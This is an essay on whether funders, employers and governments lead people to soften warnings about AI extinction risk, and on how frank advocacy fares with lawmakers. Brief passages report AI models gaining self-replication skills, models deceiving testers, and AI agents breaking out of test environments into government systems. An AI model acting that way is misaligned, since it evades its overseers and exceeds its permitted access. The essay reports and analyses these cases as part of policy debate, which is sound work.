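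On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now willing to support work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy projects, and some research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a huge change. In its appeal to donors the next day, it still gave conservative groups as an example of what might not suit Good Ventures.

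### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a lobbying group in Washington that warned Congress about catastrophic risks from AI. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. If funders avoid outspoken groups, one would expect closures like this one.

The Center wanted a law that would require a licence for developers of the most powerful systems, have independent auditors evaluate those systems, and give the government emergency powers. In two years, its staff met congressional staff more than 400 times and persuaded lawmakers' offices to improve three draft bills. Even this group did not always emphasise catastrophic risk. It held briefings on AI in education and the workplace because congressional staff already cared about those subjects, and its 2025 plan asked for smaller measures, such as whistleblower protection.

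A former employee who wrote an account of the Center's closure at first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. People who knew the funders disagreed, and said the main reason was the Center's own failings. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. After hearing this, the employee placed more of the blame on the Center's mistakes.

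Donors' grants also suggest no general objection to lobbying. Open Philanthropy gave large grants to another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center for AI Policy itself more than once.

The former employee still thought that funders judged advocates too strictly. A poor research paper usually wastes only money, whereas a clumsy lobbyist can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help to pass a bad law that stays in force for decades. Funders therefore wanted exceptional, very experienced leaders. Under American tax law, donors also cannot deduct gifts to organisations that mainly lobby. For these reasons, a donor who was happy to hear about extinction could still prefer to fund a think tank.

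Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, estimated that AI governance groups employ about three researchers for every advocate, measured in full-time-equivalent posts. The ratio depends on how one classifies think tanks such as RAND, where researchers also talk to officials. The former employee thought five to one was more realistic, or 13 to one if technical researchers are included. He also guessed that about $20 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of all spending on AI safety, went to direct lobbying, but thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent.

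Both men had worked for a lobbying group that needed donations, so they had an interest in showing that advocacy was short of money. However, the leaders surveyed in February 2026 also favoured more advocacy. In any case, a ratio of researchers to advocates does not show how many people in either group mention extinction, since an advocate may work only on deepfakes and a researcher may publish papers about human extinction.

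The Center's closure would be stronger evidence that funders are biased against frankness if the Center had been well run. Even funders who like blunt warnings might have refused to support an organisation with these problems.

### Pressure on donors and the groups they fund

Donors have some reason to worry about being blamed for what their grantees do. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz said that he and his wife made a grant in 2019 to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him. He had once suggested giving a large sum to an independent body so that he would not have to answer for its choices, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

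AI safety groups have faced similar criticism. AlgorithmWatch objected to a policy specialist in a senator's office partly because of who had paid for the fellowship. When the Center for AI Policy started work in Washington, journalists often portrayed groups connected with effective altruism as the naive or corrupt projects of billionaires. The former employee thought coverage had become much friendlier by 2025. This may be because reporters had realised that the AI companies had more influence.

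The pressure became more direct in autumn 2025. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. OpenAI, which was in a legal dispute with Elon Musk, sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, including the campaign group Encode, demanding documents that included their communications about Musk. TechCrunch reported that many non-profit leaders would speak to it only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups.

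This is good evidence of self-censorship, since the leaders said things anonymously that they would not say under their own names. It is not evidence that they were hiding a belief about extinction. The subpoenas went to groups that had opposed OpenAI on issues such as its corporate structure and state legislation. Sacks's accusation is more relevant, because anyone who warns of extinction can expect the same charge of fearmongering.

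This kind of pressure can affect donors too. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he was anxious about "potential retribution" for his political work in national elections. He went ahead despite the anxiety because he believed in the work, but he was less willing to accept such pressure for projects he had doubts about.

### The expected donations from Anthropic's staff

Good Ventures may soon have far less influence over the field, because Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) put the pledges at about $38 billion, based on the company's valuation that February. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.

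Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If they gave 1 per cent of this to AI safety each year, they would match what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. Other employees will also have money to give, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund.

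Little of this money has reached non-profits so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring after the flotation. Much of what they give may go to global health or animal welfare, and historians of philanthropy note that few technology executives have given their fortunes away.

Transformer predicts that AI safety money will mostly go to work that is acceptable to Anthropic. This would probably favour groups that test models, research ways to make AI systems pursue the right goals, or draft practical rules for companies over groups that want to halt development, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter on an effective altruism forum expected donors in the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation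 because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

Holden Karnofsky's views make the prediction more plausible. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. He may well be right that companies will accept such measures more readily, and his colleagues may sincerely agree with him. Their donations would then favour company-friendly work even if none of them thought about their shares. If safety research speeds up AI, these donations could make that problem worse by paying for the research that developers find easiest to use.

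The donors might not object to talk of extinction itself. Anthropic's chief executive signed the 2023 extinction statement, and some of his staff may be glad to fund people who repeat the warning, as long as those people don't conclude that Anthropic should stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute both warns of extinction and wants development to stop, so a refusal to fund it would not show which position had put donors off. A better test would be whether donors fund a well-run group that talks about extinction constantly but accepts that companies will go on building more powerful systems.

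Some of the money may also go to people who want stricter rules for the industry. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given about $400,000 to four political candidates, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, whom advocates regard as champions of AI safety. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support regulation. These donors are willing to see some limits on AI companies, but they are not defying their employer, which also supports regulation.

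Non-profits may turn some of the money down, as METR already does with gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. METR benefits from being independent, because a group that takes money from Anthropic's shareholders could look like their lobbying arm. By contrast, Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the companies, and several well-known organisations have no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. If the strictest evaluators refuse the new money and the others accept it, the groups with the closest ties to Anthropic will be able to grow fastest.

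## What do jobs in companies, government and universities reward?

A foundation can influence what people say by choosing whom to fund. Employers have more ways to do this, because they choose whom to hire, promote and dismiss. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares.

### Shares and promises not to criticise

Shares usually vest, meaning that staff earn them gradually and lose any unearned part if they leave. A researcher who resigns in protest, or is fired for speaking out, can therefore lose a great deal of money. Even after her shares have vested, she has a reason to be discreet, since they will be worth less if lawmakers act on her warning and slow the company down.

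OpenAI went further and put at risk equity that staff had already earned. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that the company had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them ever to criticise the company or to say that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had left in April without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

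Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it, but Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their equity. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made them a matching promise.

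The threat could keep former employees quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out. But the agreement was about criticism of OpenAI, so a former employee who had signed could still tell a reporter that superintelligence might kill everyone, as long as she did not add that OpenAI was being reckless about it. In practice, it is hard to discuss the risk without discussing OpenAI, because a reporter would next ask about her old employer.

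Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, which give departing staff extra money in return for signing. After Oliver Habryka raised the matter publicly in mid-2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that Anthropic had never tied these clauses to vested equity and had begun to remove them. He said anyone who had signed one was now free to say so and to raise safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Former employees disputed this, saying their agreements had explicitly forbidden disclosure and Anthropic had rejected at least one attempt to change the wording.

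Refusing Anthropic's terms cost less, because the person gave up a bonus but kept what they had already earned. At both companies, though, the agreements were secret, so when a former employee said nothing, outsiders could not tell whether she was content or had signed one. In October 2024 Anthropic added to its safety policy a commitment that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

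In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent body. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other channels have failed. The letter listed human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI systems.

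The letter's signatures are better evidence of pressure than its text. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any of the companies to sign by name. The signatories were willing to describe the danger, but most of those with a job to lose censored themselves by withholding their names.

OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. California has since passed a law, signed in September 2025, that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their own managers. The law gives much less protection to employees who talk to a newspaper.

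### Employees who spoke up in 2026

Two years later, in July 2026, far more employees of leading AI companies, over 1,100 in all, signed a public warning called Pacing the Frontier (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included Dario Amodei, four of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

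The statement did not mention extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised it as "masterfully worded". He thought the omission helped attract signatures, because people could support the request without endorsing a particular view of the danger, though he would have been more explicit himself. Some signatories were blunter in the personal comments that Pacing the Frontier published beside the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

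The 2023 extinction statement named the worst outcome but made no specific request, whereas the 2026 statement asked for something a government could do and described the danger more mildly. Organisers who want many signatures may find it hard to both mention extinction and make a specific request. Leaving out the word "extinction" to get more signatures is a kind of self-censorship by the group, though it also means that signatories who do not expect extinction do not have to say that they do.

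It is harder to judge how much courage signing required. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported that Anthropic had publicly backed the petition, while Google replied with a general statement about developing AI safely. OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, said that the world might at some point need to pace the rate of progress. A tally that thezvi reproduced gives the share of staff who had signed by the first evening:

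| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share was highest at Anthropic, the company whose chief executive had signed. This may be because people find it easier to speak when their employer agrees, or because Anthropic hires more people who worry about AI. The percentages are a poor measure of how many employees agree with the statement, because the LinkedIn totals include staff in every kind of job and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

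Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, spoke about extinction without his employer's support. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He presented this as a reason to trust him, since he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but this makes his accusation more believable, because it gave him a reason to keep quiet about OpenAI's conduct. Mills noted that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested, as one would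 expect if vesting delays protests. Coxon is an exception, but he had much less to lose than someone with several years of shares still to come.

More surprisingly, Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for getting superintelligence to pursue the right goals. He thought the risk from present models was low.

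TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted a second serving employee, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said developers believe AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. He thought senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. He said developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win the race.

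People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considers it new that important staff publicly agreed with the researcher while keeping their jobs. Their posts are strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic forbids its researchers to mention extinction. One sign of pressure from an employer would be that people speak plainly only after they leave, but these staff did so while still employed.

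Those posts cannot show what a less senior or less valued employee could say without being punished. Hubinger and Marks both do safety research, so talking about danger is close to their job. Both also defended their choice to stay. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best, and Marks said he hoped his work would reduce the risk. An employee who said that extinction was likely and that Anthropic should therefore close would test the company's tolerance much more. Coxon, who came closest to that position, had already left. If people who reach his conclusion usually resign, the remaining staff will be those who think the work is worth doing, even if Anthropic silences no one.

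### Do executives soften what they say?

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Critics outside the companies make a very similar complaint, that company leaders talked openly about extinction in 2023 and then moved on to more optimistic subjects.

OpenAI's publications give that complaint some support. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, the company promised to operate as if the risks of very advanced AI were "existential". When it announced a research team on controlling superintelligence that July, it warned that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, does not mention extinction, though it calls for researchers to solve the problem of getting AI to act on people's long-term wishes. In recommendations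 published that November, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic".

But Altman had already avoided the subject in 2023. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs and did not correct him. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. What he says about extinction risk seems to depend on the occasion at least as much as on the year.

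Anthropic's language has softened less, partly because it was more guarded to begin with. In its main statement of its views on safety, from March 2023, the company already described the risks as "catastrophic". In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that developers would have no way to control the technology. Two months later he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, without using the word "extinction". Hubinger's remark in 2026 that there was no plan yet for superintelligence does not strictly contradict Amodei's July statement, since a problem without a solution may still be solvable. But a lawmaker who heard only that statement would have been far less worried than one who read Hubinger's remark.

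Anthropic's official reply to Coxon was also mild. A spokesperson quoted in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* said the company had always been open about the "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" of AI and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Hubinger had written plainly that his estimate was over 10 per cent, but the same article reported it as under 10 per cent.

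On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon resigned, Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. Amodei said that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that he warned in particular of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and of developers losing control of their models.

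Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He gave equal weight to the danger that AI would concentrate power in a few hands, as The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* reported. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quoted him cautioning against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", and he proposed a middle path.

Neither man used the word "extinction" in these reported remarks. Amodei's phrase comes close, since most listeners would understand that a risk to humanity as a whole could include everyone's death. Altman's phrase is less specific, since humanity could lose control of the future and survive. The word "doomerism" also suggests that people who predict the worst are mistaken because of their temperament, which makes it a little harder for the next speaker to say that he expects everyone to die.

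Yoshua Bengio spoke at the same meeting as co-chair of a scientific panel that the UN had set up. He has named extinction many times in his academic work, and he told the council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that the dangers were "real and imminent", but the published quotations do not include the word "extinction" either. Commercial interest could explain its absence from the executives' quotations, but not from his. He differed from the executives over blame. He urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices" that the companies had made. An employer's interests may therefore show up more in whether people hold the company responsible for a danger than in how severe they say it is.

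Geoffrey Hinton, in a well-known case, felt that his job limited what he could say. He left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, as Fourlis (2026) recalled in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, though he also said at the time that Google had acted responsibly. On 16 September 2026 he met members of Congress behind closed doors. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reported that he gave them "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. Afterwards he told reporters that AI would "get out of control unless we do something".

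The newspaper quotations from Hinton did not include the word "extinction", although he has elsewhere put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent within about 30 years. He may have used the word in the room without being quoted. He no longer has an employer to protect, so its absence from the quotations is poor evidence of pressure. This is also a reason not to read too much into similar gaps in what Altman and Amodei said.

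There is good evidence of self-censorship at the companies, and the best-documented part concerns criticism of the employer. OpenAI's old exit agreements were a form of deliberate concealment, because they barred departing staff from revealing that the agreements existed, but they did not conceal a belief about extinction. Coxon says that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which would be evidence that they conceal such a belief, but he has not named anyone.

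### Governments that dropped the word "safety"

Civil servants have no shares to lose, but their work depends on what ministers want. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. His department listed such risks as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

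The United States followed in June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The new centre would focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Neither government said it was trying to avoid the subject of extinction. In Britain, research on bias explicitly lost out, and bias mostly worries a different group of people. The American wording is less favourable to work on extinction because it limits officials to demonstrable risks, and nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance. Those officials will find it easier to justify testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent. A researcher could still study loss of control by testing for early signs of it,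 such as models that deceive their testers.

Firmer evidence of pressure on vocabulary comes from before the American institute was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency had sent outside scientists a new version of their partnership agreement. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A scientist who wanted to keep working with the agency could tell from these changes which words to leave out of a proposal. President Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026, in which he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, would have given American officials the same hint.

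Gabriel Alfour complains that the British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, leaves out extinction. The report does have a section on loss of control, the route to extinction that worries the field most. It includes tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, and models' success rate on these tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. If Alfour is right about the omission, a minister could learn from the report that AI is getting harder to control, but not that many experts working on the problem fear that losing control could kill everyone.

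An institute has ordinary reasons to write like this. Its scientists can measure whether a model copies a file, but they would have to argue for any claim about what happens to humanity afterwards. Civil servants in any field also generally need permission to speak publicly about their work. Such rules keep private opinions about extinction out of official publications even when no minister objects to them.

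David Krueger left the British institute in early 2024 after spending six months helping to set it up. He now runs Evitable, an organisation that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence, and believes that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Krueger had signed the extinction statement before he joined the institute, so his views on the subject were already public when the government hired him. After he left, he began to criticise the work itself, the same subject that company contracts discouraged people from discussing. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he has called many of the methods in use "silly".

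Of the three mechanisms, selection is the main one in government. Ministers choose which risks an institute should study, and the staff then publish truthful reports on those risks. The American partnership agreement is the exception, because it gave individual scientists a direct reason to censor themselves.

### What reviewers can check

Academics have the most formal freedom to talk about extinction, and a professor with a permanent post is very unlikely to lose it for making a pessimistic forecast. The pressure falls on young researchers, who need published papers to get a post. Reviewers for a machine-learning conference can check whether an experiment supports its conclusion and whether a new method beats the old ones on a standard test. They have no comparable way to check an argument that a system nobody has built would kill everyone.

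Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described this difference in outlook in his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. He distinguished an engineering approach, which starts from experiments on present systems, from a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about much more advanced systems. Most machine-learning researchers prefer the engineering approach, and Steinhardt argued that they underrate the philosophical one. He also thought that experiments on present systems taught researchers more about future ones than many philosophers expected. Reviewers who prefer the engineering approach can reject a paper about extinction in good faith, because it seems to them like weak science.

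Safety researchers adapted to this long ago. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues, helped to make the subject respectable in machine learning. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess instead of clearing it up. Amodei and his colleagues acknowledged the public debate about superintelligence, but wrote that researchers did not need such extreme scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They did this openly, so it was not concealment, but students who learned the field from papers like this one could spend years on problems like the robot's without having to form a view on extinction.

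The choice also had scientific advantages. A researcher can test whether a robot hides the mess, and a colleague who doubts the result can repeat the experiment. If extinction is a real danger, the people trying to prevent it will need results like these. But dangers that are hard to test for get less attention, however serious they are.

Researchers may find the danger more plausible than their papers suggest. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent of those who answered, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher who holds this view has little reason to mention it in a paper about image recognition, so leaving it out does not show that she is afraid to express it.

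In an August 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that it had been hard to accept that the research he had devoted his life to might be dangerous, and that people naturally look for reasons to feel good about their work. Academics who feel this way may avoid asking whether their research is dangerous even when avoiding the question wouldn't help their careers.

Eminent academics can also get the subject into leading journals. In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that unchecked AI progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". It was a policy article, not a research report, and its best-known authors had won the highest prizes in their field long before. A doctoral student who made the same argument would have to persuade a hiring committee that it counted as computer science, and developing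 a benchmark would be a safer career choice.

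## Does speaking plainly about extinction persuade people or put them off?

The evidence so far suggests that a frank warning about extinction can persuade a fair number of the lawmakers who agree to a meeting, but that other messages are better at getting the public to act. Many people in AI safety leave extinction out of their briefings because they expect politicians to stop listening. If they are right, leaving it out is a sensible tactic, whatever their employers and funders want.

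### ControlAI's briefings

According to Alfour, policy experts told ControlAI that politicians were not open to hearing about extinction, superintelligence or binding rules, and some advised it to stick to "current issues". Alfour thought the experts had misunderstood the problem, because politicians who had never heard of the danger could hardly have rejected warnings about it.

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024. It first sends a politician a cold email to get their attention. A staff member then meets the politician to explain superintelligence, the risk of extinction and what it would take to prevent it. Finally, ControlAI asks the politician to act publicly, starting by signing a statement. Alfour says he can skip the persuasion that most campaigners would put before action, because people who learn about the danger already want to stay alive.

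By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had signed. Alfour also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords that January, one about extinction risk from AI and one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

The text the politicians signed is milder than the briefings, and signing it did not require them to say that they personally expect anyone to die. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It then describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

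### What the signatures are worth

One reader of Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. That same month 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots, so a few dozen signatures might show only that some MPs dislike AI. The reader also gave little weight to the Lords debates, since the Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day.

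Alfour replied that he had meant to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, not to measure ControlAI's impact. The signatures support this, because 112 politicians signed a text with "extinction" in its first sentence. But they cannot show that the alternatives to his campaign "don't work", as he had also written.

The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses. Of the politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed afterwards. The rate would probably be lower across all politicians, because those who ignored the campaign's email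 never had a meeting.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rates it among the fastest. That is less clear if one counts only MPs, who have most of the power:

| Campaign | What it asked MPs to do | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign its statement | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
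| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI did no better than Zero Hour by this measure, and worse than the other two. But it had only about three people working on British lawmakers, started with no contacts in Parliament, and was raising a subject that hardly anyone there knew. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net-zero emissions target, and 61 per cent of the public wanted a referendum before the People's Pledge began. Experts had considered ControlAI's warning unmentionable, so recruiting MPs as fast as Zero Hour, an established climate campaign, is a respectable result.

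### From signatures to a bill

Another reader thought that information might be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but that the politician would have to accept the worldview behind a law to vote for one that costs companies a lot of money. Alfour conceded that there were statements but no laws so far, and said he wanted a series of public actions, each harder than the last.

Some more concrete actions have followed. In March 2026, 11 MPs proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of the signatories, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government refused, according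 to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Not all the politicians who took up the cause have used ControlAI's language. Sobel did not mention extinction in the passages of his speech that Pinsent Masons quotes. He called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said that Britain needed to "take back control". The letter to Burnham described a security threat. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the statement, was much blunter, warning that an uncontrollable technology "could extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026). ControlAI's frank briefings seem to have led a few politicians to speak frankly too, but more prefer to talk about national security.

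On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". He promised to make human control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The September letter had asked him to seek an international agreement through the G20. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* traced his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and mentioned losing control but not extinction.

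A Commons committee had called for new legislation less than two weeks earlier. It wanted a regulator that could pause dangerous training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The summary of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cited recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Chris Bloore, one of the committee's 11 members, had signed ControlAI's statement. ControlAI may have made the committee and the prime minister more willing to listen, but the incidents and the official advice look like more direct causes.

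### Who praised the book

Soares's evidence comes mostly from the United States. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he tells the story of the worried official at dinner and also describes how he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is a very plain warning. The responses were much better than he had expected.

He approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. He also approached people he was remotely connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost all of them thought the subject was important, and most gave a solid endorsement.

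Soares acknowledges that the endorsements on the book's cover make support for it look broader than it was, because they come only from people who said yes. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The security professionals are better evidence because Soares reports how many he asked, but he asked only seven and does not say how he chose them. They also had a whole book in which to follow the argument, whereas an advocate in a minister's office may have 20 minutes.

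Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had agreed to do so in public when Soares wrote. Its frankness had apparently persuaded them, but politicians also have voters, donors and party leaders to think about, so an advocate who convinces one may still get no visible support.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has since gone further than an endorsement. He met Soares and Yudkowsky in February 2026, and in September he and congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would cover any system able to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper said the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders had been attacking powerful companies and billionaires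 for decades, so he was much easier to convince than most politicians that some of them were endangering everyone.

### What the veto of SB 1047 shows

SB 1047 was a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Soares describes it as little more than a duty to file annual safety reports, though it would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The legislature weakened the bill and then passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

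Soares had advised friends who were drafting the bill to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them took the veto as proof that this advice was completely wrong, and thought that weakening the bill a little more might have saved it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, also argued that a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass.

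Soares drew the opposite conclusion, based on how politicians talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said it would set America back in its race with China. JD Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry, and Soares inferred that nobody had got the real message across. He also thought the bill was so mild that it made its supporters look suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

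The veto is roughly what either side would have predicted. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. That objection supports Soares's view, because a governor who feared that the largest models might kill everyone would probably not have raised it. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill and would have fought a stronger one harder, which supports Shlegeris's view. Soares himself accepts that the evidence did not favour either side.

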